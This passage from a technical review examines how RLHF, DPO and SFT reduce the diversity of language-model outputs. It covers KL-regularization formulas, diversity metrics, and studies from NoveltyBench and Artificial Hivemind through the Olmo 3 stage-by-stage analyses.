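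GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The intuition comes from cases in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a distribution with two peaks, so it must either choose one peak or stretch across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, whichever direction it uses. Also, adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is not the same as minimizing forward KL towards a target. It produces a different optimum:

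$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal scores again keep their original odds. When scores differ and β is small, Λ moves very close to the highest score, so the top answer's denominator shrinks towards zero and its probability grows. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the combined share of all the other answers can't exceed

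$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{top}))}{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the gap in score between the top answer and the runner-up. (The proof is about problem-solving strategies, but the mathematics is the same.)

The forward penalty is still gentler in the 60–40 example. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, solving for Λ shows that the trained model gives the majority's answer 89% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, it gives the other answer about once in 80 attempts, while under reverse KL it would effectively never do so. Forward KL can therefore preserve rare answers much better, but an assistant that gives the same answer 99% of the time will still seem repetitive.

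*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small model on mathematics, and suggests that this was because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. If so, forward KL did preserve more variety in practice. But neither direction corrects a reference model that already gives good answers too little probability. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains under a family of alternative penalties.

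### Where real training departs from the formula

All these calculations assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how far actual results can differ. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and rewarded both answers equally as long as the format was correct. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original odds at every value of β. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but the formula can't explain any run that settled on 2.

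This is probably because training uses limited samples, so a number that happens to come up more often early on is reinforced more. If so, real training can narrow the outputs more than the theory predicts. The narrowing happened without a reward model or any human preferences, so predicted approval can't have caused it.

Developers often end training before it reaches the optimum, and this early stopping preserves more of the model's original variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under idealized learning, the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly, so the odds can change exponentially. Stopping halfway could therefore preserve much more than half of the rarer answers. The outputs users see depend on when training stops. Xiao and colleagues, who believe OpenAI uses early stopping, rightly object that it can't remove the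 bias completely, because the model is still moving towards the same target.

The formula also assumes that the scores are correct, but reward models make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues include a noise term, but it cancels out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Errors that differ between answers still affect the result. If people like two jokes equally but the reward model scores one of them 0.1 points too high, perfect training at β = 0.01 makes that joke about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The overrated joke could be familiar or strange. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of reward errors when they are heavy-tailed.

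DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF but can produce a different model. It learns from a fixed set of answers, and Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that it performs worse when these differ from what the model now writes. Also, if a pair of jokes appears in the data only once, the label records which joke won, not a 60–40 split. DPO can keep improving its fit to that pair by making the winner more likely relative to the loser, well past the 58 to 1 that the formula gives for that split at β = 0.1. This stops only when other pairs pull the model in a different direction or training ends. Knowing β is therefore not enough to calculate how narrow a model trained with DPO will be.

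## Measuring diversity before and after training

In practice, training can stop short of the distribution that the formula predicts, or narrow the outputs more than it predicts, so researchers have to measure the change in diversity. They give a model the same prompt many times before and after a stage of training, and compare how much the answers vary. Each choice they make in this procedure can change the result.

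### Setting up the comparison

The prompts should have many good answers. If a prompt has only one good answer, as an arithmetic problem does, less variety after training usually means the model makes fewer mistakes.

Larger samples are more likely to include a model's rare answers. Suppose a model tells the "mugged" pun 90% of the time. Five requests will produce only that pun 59% of the time, ten requests 35%, and fifty requests 0.5%. The number of different answers also grows with the number of samples, so a count from ten samples isn't comparable with one from fifty.

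Both models should run at the same temperature. Many studies set it to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Some also use top-p sampling, which removes some variety before the measurement. At a setting of 0.9, it keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

The researchers then need a metric and a null, which is the value the metric would have if the claimed effect were absent. An average similarity of 0.8 between a model's answers doesn't by itself show that training reduced diversity, or that the model's answers are less varied than people's. For the first claim, researchers can use the same model before training as the null. For the second, they need people's answers to the same prompts.

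### Five jokes and five metrics

Suppose a model answers five requests with these jokes:

1. Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged.
2. Why did the espresso call the police? It got mugged.
3. Somebody mugged my latte, so officers are investigating.
4. Why did the cold brew skip college? It took a gap year.
5. Decaf is coffee that gave up on its dreams.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
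|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams (here, pairs of neighbouring words) | Share of all word pairs that are different | 35 of 44, or 80% |
| Mean embedding distance | 1 minus the average similarity in meaning | 0.38 |
| Entailment-based diversity | Contradictions minus entailments | Close to 0 |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of different jokes | 2.5 |
| Distinct ideas | Jokes that are not versions of one another | 3 |

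An n-gram is a run of *n* words. Joke 3 retells the pun from joke 1 but shares no word pairs with it, so this metric counts it as entirely new. Jokes 1 and 4 have different punchlines but share "why did" and "did the", so the metric counts them as partly the same. A model that told one pun in a hundred wordings would score very well.

An embedding model turns each joke into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they are identical. Suppose the three versions of the pun have a similarity of 0.9 with one another and every other pair has 0.5. The average similarity is then 0.62, which gives a distance of 0.38.

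The Vendi Score uses the same similarities but also takes account of how they are arranged. It puts them in a table *K* with one row and one column per joke, divides by the number of jokes *n*, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Five identical jokes have a Vendi Score of 1, five jokes with no similarity score 5, and these five score 2.5. If all ten pairs had a similarity of 0.62 instead, the mean distance would still be 0.38, but the Vendi Score would rise to 2.8 because no group of jokes would be more alike than the rest.

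Entailment-based diversity uses a language model to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Joke 2 arguably implies joke 1, since espresso is coffee, but most of the other jokes neither imply nor contradict each other. Replacing joke 5 with "The coffee never got mugged" would probably raise the score because it contradicts joke 1, even though it's essentially the same joke. Counting distinct ideas comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but someone has to decide what counts as the same idea.

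Other studies measure token entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads probability over the next token. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates this from variety in finished outputs and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Lower token entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model produces fewer different jokes.

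### Summaries before and after RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares how SFT and RLHF affect the diversity of a model's outputs. Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitating human summaries and then by RLHF with β = 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts at temperature 1.

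The RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much less diverse, as measured by distinct n-grams and embedding distance. Its summaries of different posts were also less diverse, but the gap was much smaller. Entailment-based diversity showed no meaningful difference either way, perhaps because summaries of one post rarely contradict each other, however they are worded.

The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across posts, these summaries were at least as diverse as ordinary SFT summaries on the first two metrics. Using a reward model therefore doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts more alike, and the extra similarity after RLHF must come from how RLHF uses the scores.

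Raising the KL penalty reduced both the diversity of outputs for a single post and their quality. In a perfectly trained model, a higher penalty should preserve more variety, so this result suggests that these models were some distance from the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of diversity in a second set of models, which followed general instructions. They suspect the metrics are the reason, because they suit short texts better than the long answers these models gave. The SFT model used as the baseline may also have lacked diversity already, because it had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

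The summarization result is good evidence that RLHF can reduce diversity more than SFT alone does. It doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed, because the study didn't measure the base model's diversity.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compares Llama-2-7B, a base model, with its chat version. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine, and the chat model's customers were more alike. When the models continued "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, the chat model's texts formed distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. Mohammadi attributes the difference to RLHF, but Meta had also trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

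### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three are checkpoints from Tulu, an open post-training recipe, saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after the full recipe. The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct.

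When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the trained models strongly favoured 7. On a standard statistical measure, their answers were roughly ten times as far from an even distribution as the base model's, or more. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

The trained models spread their choices more evenly when they wrote ten numbers in one reply, and at 70 billion parameters some spread them more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats. Their lists most often had no repeats, while the base model's usually had three, as truly random lists do. A fair random process would produce a list with no repeats only about once in 650 tries. Measuring only how often each number appeared would not have revealed that the trained models were avoiding repeats.

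A predictable player is easier to beat at rock paper scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the model's probabilities for each move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. They also had each model play hide and seek as the hider. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

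| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The researchers held poetry contests on four subjects, with five short poems each from the base model, the full Tulu model and Llama-Instruct. People compared poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. In each contest, the base model wrote the poem judged most original. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four about once in 81 tries. Its winning poem about coffee mentions adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the two trained models wrote about aroma and the morning.

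The base model never came first for pleasantness, and its poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Across all the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. In this small test, raters rewarded pleasantness and hardly penalized originality. A reward model trained on such choices would give poems little or no credit for originality.

### Comparing models with people

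*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 finished assistants on 1,100 prompts that have many possible answers. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. The researchers counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names would not count as different. They labelled 1,000 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix.

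GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.3 and Claude 3 Opus 2.0. The smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, gave 6.7. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same company, but GPT-4o's were slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini's.

For a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts. As a group, they gave more varied answers than the three leading models in the comparison. When asked to name a grey filly living in the mountains, they each suggested a different name, including Oolong and Greg. In five attempts, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist three times, with small changes in spelling, and two names beginning with Luna.

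The eight people all worked or studied at the same university, so a broader group would probably have varied even more. But a group may be the wrong comparison for some prompts, because one person who recommends a car will usually recommend the same car the next day. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues accept that users may want the same consistency from an assistant. The benchmark also includes no base models, so it can show that assistants vary less than people but not that approval training is the reason.

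On the NoveltyBench (2025) leaderboard, every model's number of different answers is exactly 1.00 higher than in the paper, so one of the two sets of scores is presumably off by one. This doesn't affect the ranking, but Claude 3 Opus gives either two or three different answers depending on which set is right.

The leaderboard's entries all date from March 2025, so they don't show whether current models have improved. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects results from several creativity benchmarks. It lists writing scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but no NoveltyBench score for either.

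Other tests suggest that newer models still repeat themselves. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model chose each name at random from a list of 14.

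### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known study of similarity between models. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

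Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers formed two groups on a two-dimensional plot, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

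Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The plot had also discarded most of the information in the embeddings, since its two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data.

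This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied, because one dominant metaphor is more repetitive than two equally common ones. The choice of time as the subject is a more serious problem, because it was unusually likely to show repetition. Of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance, time produced the least variety within each model.

They object mainly to using answers to unrelated prompts as the null. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a language and usually a format, so they will always look more alike than answers to unrelated prompts. They therefore measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They grouped the answers by idea in two ways, by clustering their embeddings and by having a language model label them.

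| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, original study | not reported | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Even so, pairs from this test exceeded 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as different ideas did under clustering, and 3.1 times as often under labelling. The effect remains, but is far smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

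The evidence of similarity between different models looks weaker under the new null. The lowest average similarity, 0.71, is about what two different ideas would produce. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number of models would be 1 if every model wrote in its own way and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, so eight is closer to 1.

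The stricter null also has a weakness, because it uses answers from models. If all of them share a style, answers with different ideas look more alike, and the comparison understates how much the models repeat one another. But people would sometimes repeat one another too. "Time is a river" is an old metaphor, so models that use it often may be reflecting what people write. Only human answers could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

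On the original measure, the newer models' outputs were no more diverse. The average similarity between outputs from the same model was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported. Neither study compared models before and after approval training, so shared training text could explain the similarity as well as approval training could.

### Models that vary more than people

In its experiments with existing language models, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses human answers as the null. Its metric is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which it calls a collision. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives the collision ratio:

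$$R = \frac{P(\text{two model answers match})}{P(\text{two human answers match})}$$

A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than people do.

The study tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. When they answered questions from three large opinion surveys on behalf of particular demographic groups, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was the closest to the human level. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level.

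For programming, the researchers replaced exact matches with a measure of structural similarity between programs. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. However, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong solutions. The survey results don't have this problem, and the size of the loss there still depends heavily on the model.

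### How comparisons go wrong

Sampling two models at different temperatures can make one look less diverse when the models are the same. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the two answers differ in a single token. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, the rarer answer appears only 4% of the time. Comparing a base model at temperature 1 with a commercial assistant at a lower default will therefore show a loss of diversity even if training changed nothing. West and Potts addressed a related problem by using temperature to account for differences in entropy, and the trained models' bias in choosing numbers remained.

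Length can distort the score in a similar way. If an assistant adds "Here is a coffee joke for you" to the start of each of the five jokes, the share of distinct word pairs falls from 80% to 56%, though the jokes are the same. Trained models often write longer answers with standard openings. Kirk and colleagues used a version of the n-gram metric that corrects for length, but still thought length could have confounded their instruction-following results.

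Failed responses make base models look more varied than they are. If a model is asked for a joke about coffee and drifts into a forum thread, most metrics count the difference as diversity. Raising an assistant's temperature to match the base model can cause the same problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that far down a Qwen model's ranking of possible next tokens, good options were mixed with bad ones, so a higher temperature made both more likely. They count diversity only among valid answers. West and Potts discarded poems of the wrong length, which removed some failures but also hid how often the base model failed.

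The last error is to treat diversity as novelty, since none of the five metrics compares a joke with existing jokes. The Creativity Index, developed by Ximing Lu and colleagues, compares a text with existing writing by searching for passages that already appear on the web. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a fall of about 30% in an automated index of linguistic creativity after alignment, which matches the result Lu and colleagues reported. This is more direct evidence of lost novelty than any similarity score. But the index measures wording, so an old plot in new sentences would still score well, and alignment here covers more than training on predicted approval.

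## Finding which training stage loses the diversity

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can show that diversity fell, but not at which stage of training. To find the stage, researchers need a checkpoint from the end of each one. If the base model produces twenty different coffee jokes, the SFT checkpoint produces eight and the DPO checkpoint produces six, most of the loss happened during SFT. Companies rarely release these intermediate checkpoints, so the best evidence comes from a few open projects.

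The most useful of these is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoints from every stage along with the training data, so outsiders can see both when the outputs changed and what the model was learning from at the time. Three lines of models descend from the same base model:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning.
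- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages with different data.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 of these models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at the same temperature. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning and compared the final answers, mainly by mean embedding distance. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

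| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

A training stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages left. DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, or 37%, but only 4 of Think's remaining 38, or 11%. Proportionally, DPO narrowed Instruct about as much as SFT had.

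SFT can also increase diversity. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT on a broader set of answers raised this to 62%.

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think's outputs narrowed so much because only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote its SFT answers, while Instruct learned from more sources. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether the answers include reasoning, and Think and Instruct started SFT from different checkpoints. The researchers claim only that the stage where diversity is lost varies with the data, and they call for experiments that change the data directly.

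The averages also combine very different tasks. For stories, SFT caused most of the loss in these models. By the paper's scores, it removed 56% of the base model's diversity in Think and 49% in Instruct, while DPO removed only another 6% and 9%. DPO had a much larger effect on Instruct's summaries of news articles, where it removed 44% of the base model's diversity on one dataset and 53% on another.

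Reinforcement learning had little effect on average diversity, but it removed another 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct's answers to a set of school mathematics problems. Predicted approval is an unlikely cause of that loss because the reward for mathematics came from a program. Some of the loss was also due to wrong answers disappearing.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity, but they improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the same school problems, compared with 93% for Think, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have stayed diverse partly because training had changed their writing so little.

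### Switching off the visible reasoning

The Think models might give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover and conclude that training had made the model itself less diverse.

Their detailed results support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final Think model's average distance was 0.12 with or without reasoning. The exceptions are the three summarization tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, removing reasoning raised the distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and on the two sets of news articles it roughly doubled the distance. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety probably comes from their lower quality. The Think models had not been trained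 to answer without reasoning, which makes these results harder to interpret.

A study of character names by Mozo Quesada and colleagues provides a more natural test, because some of its 20 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on. Turning it on did not change the concentration of names.

### Studies that put the main loss at DPO

By contrast, *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) concludes that SFT preserves diversity and DPO causes the collapse. Liu compared the training stages of Zephyr, an assistant built on the Mistral base model, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu grouped each model's repeated answers to a question by shared wording and counted the questions on which every answer fell into one group. This happened on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% for the SFT checkpoint and 4.0% for the DPO checkpoint. Average entropy per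 token fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO.

That conclusion depends on the measure. Going from eight different answers to two is a large loss of variety, but Liu's main count doesn't include it because two groups remain. The average number of groups fell about equally at SFT and DPO. Entropy fell more at DPO, but it isn't a count of different answers.

Liu found almost no effect in Tulu 3, where the answers to only 0.5% of questions all fell into a single group after DPO and RLVR. But in West and Potts's games, a larger Tulu model did worse after both SFT and DPO, with the larger drop at SFT in hide and seek and at DPO in rock paper scissors. So even within one model family, the stage with the largest loss depends on the task.

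Karouzos and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, so their results can be compared more directly with Liu's. In Instruct, SFT removed 7% of the base model's diversity on these questions and DPO removed 48%, much as Liu would predict. In Think, SFT removed 66% and DPO 13%. The two studies' results therefore seem to differ largely because of their training data and starting points, not because of a mistake in either.

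In story writing, a study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that diversity fell most at DPO. Olmo 3's stories show a different pattern, so SFT may not be as important for fiction in other model families.

DPO does not always narrow the outputs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generally raised rewards. Functional diversity, which counts only differences that matter for the task, did not collapse and sometimes increased. But Meta had already post-trained this model, so, as with Think, earlier training may have left little diversity for DPO to remove.

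### Whether the sameness begins in pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn which answers to prefer during pretraining, which produces the base model, and that later training only reveals or strengthens those preferences. If so, SFT could sharply reduce diversity without teaching the model new preferences.

They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, in two sizes each. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and the later stages raised it only modestly. Nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers after SFT and after the later stages.

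This evidence is weaker than it seems. The prompts came from *Artificial Hivemind*, which had selected open-ended questions that models answer similarly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt often have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Fortier and colleagues also left the base models out of this comparison because those models need specially written prompts. The comparison therefore can't show how much SFT itself changed diversity.

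Their main experiments are more informative. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors concerned the five subjects they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons they expected to see. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each subject. It still favoured comparing time to a river, although no training example made that comparison. It also favoured one comparison each for nostalgia, doubt and language, but its metaphors for hope were more varied.

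Next they trained new copies with one extra metaphor for each subject. The comparison in that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of answers when the model already favoured it, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common. They also tried implausible comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, but the model did not adopt them. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

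The researchers then repeated the same implausible metaphor for time in the training data, and five to seven copies were enough to make the model use it. They conclude that SFT can amplify an existing preference but not introduce a new one. This result suggests that the difference is one of degree. Seven copies are less than 1% of the training set, and a commercial dataset with millions of examples could easily contain a popular phrase thousands of times.

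One example might seem to work only for familiar ideas, even if the model learns the same amount from an example of an unfamiliar one. Suppose one example multiplies the odds of the model using its comparison by 20. A comparison that started at 30% would rise to about 90%, but one that started at 0.1% would rise to only 2%, and a researcher who read 100 answers might hardly notice it.

### Getting a base model to repeat itself

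Fortier and colleagues also tested base models with no further training. When they gave Llama's base model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same addition, 85% of the metaphors from Olmo 3's base model and 76% of those from Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

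This is the best evidence for their view, because the researchers used no SFT examples or preference optimization. It shows that a base model can produce varied outputs in general and still give nearly the same answer each time in the setting where an assistant normally works. Some of the diversity that seems to disappear in post-training may therefore come from contexts that an assistant no longer encounters.

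But a base model may already have learned from assistants, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot text, with phrases like "Sure! Happy to help." Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's base-model training. Fortier and colleagues suspect that similar data made Qwen3 converge more easily. A base model trained only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would be a better test. If it also answered with rivers and thieves, approval-trained chatbots could not be the cause.

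The SFT experiments have a similar problem. Claude, itself an assistant, wrote the example metaphors, and the researchers used a reward model to choose which checkpoint to keep. Both choices could have let predicted approval influence an experiment meant to exclude preference optimization, though neither explains why a base model without fine-tuning prefers rivers. The experiments also cover only five subjects and test SFT on only one base model.

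Pretraining doesn't fully determine which comparison a model uses most, either. The most common comparison sometimes differed between Llama's base model, the researchers' SFT version and Meta's finished assistant. A preliminary analysis also found that how often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text was not enough alone to predict which one the model would use most.

### Lighthouse keepers called Elias

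Some favourites are hard to explain by pretraining alone. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple requests such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. Just over half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 recurring words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

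Human writers have long favoured the river of time, but not Elias the lighthouse keeper. The name Elias appeared about 2,400 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with fewer than 3 in a collection of contemporary novels. In the fiction in Olmo 3's training data, it appeared 4 times per million words in pretraining and 53 times per million in post-training.

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the 11 words in the stories used at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training.

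| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with at least one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words were more common in the data for the later stages, which fits the idea that preference training helped to spread them. But the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, there is no obvious reason why DPO would favour them. The data are public, so anyone can check this. They could also generate a thousand stories with each Olmo 3 checkpoint to see when lighthouses become common.

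Even 10.9% is far below the 88% in the finished stories, so the models did not just copy the proportions in their data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and toward whatever seems safest. That would be a form of approval based on safety rather than a preference for lighthouses.

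### How approval can enter before preference training

Even if most of the diversity loss in Olmo 3 appears during SFT, predicted approval could still be responsible for much of it. If an approval-trained assistant wrote the SFT answers, a new model can learn that assistant's narrow habits by imitation before it trains on any ranked pairs.

Other models wrote much of Olmo 3's SFT data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 supplied most of Think's answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied many of Instruct's. DeepSeek has said that it used reward models of human preferences in the last part of R1's training. QwQ-32B and GPT-4.1 probably had some training of this kind too, but the Olmo 3 report does not establish it. In a similar case, text-davinci-002 learned by imitating outputs that labelers had rated highly.

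A mathematical result from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports the idea that the source of the answers matters more than SFT as a method. If *C* is the probability of a collision (two matching answers), the difference between the training data and the model is limited by how well the model has learned the data:

$$|C_{\text{data}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

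If the divergence is 0.01 nats, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that closely learns its training answers must therefore be about as varied as they are, whether they come from varied humans or a repetitive teacher. With little data the error can go in either direction, so SFT has no built-in tendency to make outputs less varied.

This makes inheritance possible, but it doesn't prove that training on approval made the teachers less varied. They may have become repetitive through their own SFT, training on checkable problems, or preferences from pretraining. Two teachers would also be less varied than thousands of human writers even without preference training. To show that the effect of approval training is inherited, researchers would have to compare answers from the same teacher before and after preference optimization.

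### What Olmo 3's later stages tested

The DPO results are weak evidence about the effect of human raters, because Olmo 3's DPO data did not come from them. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues labeled a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred and a related 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected. Nobody compared the two answers, because the method relies on the larger model usually being better. A small loss of diversity at this stage therefore can't show that training on human approval leaves diversity intact.

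Instruct's DPO data added pairs chosen by a GPT judge, which is closer to predicted approval. Instruct also lost far more diversity at DPO than Think did. This doesn't establish that the judge caused the larger loss, because Instruct had more diversity left to lose, and its data also included longer conversations and a limit on differences in length. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one with the judge's pairs and one without.

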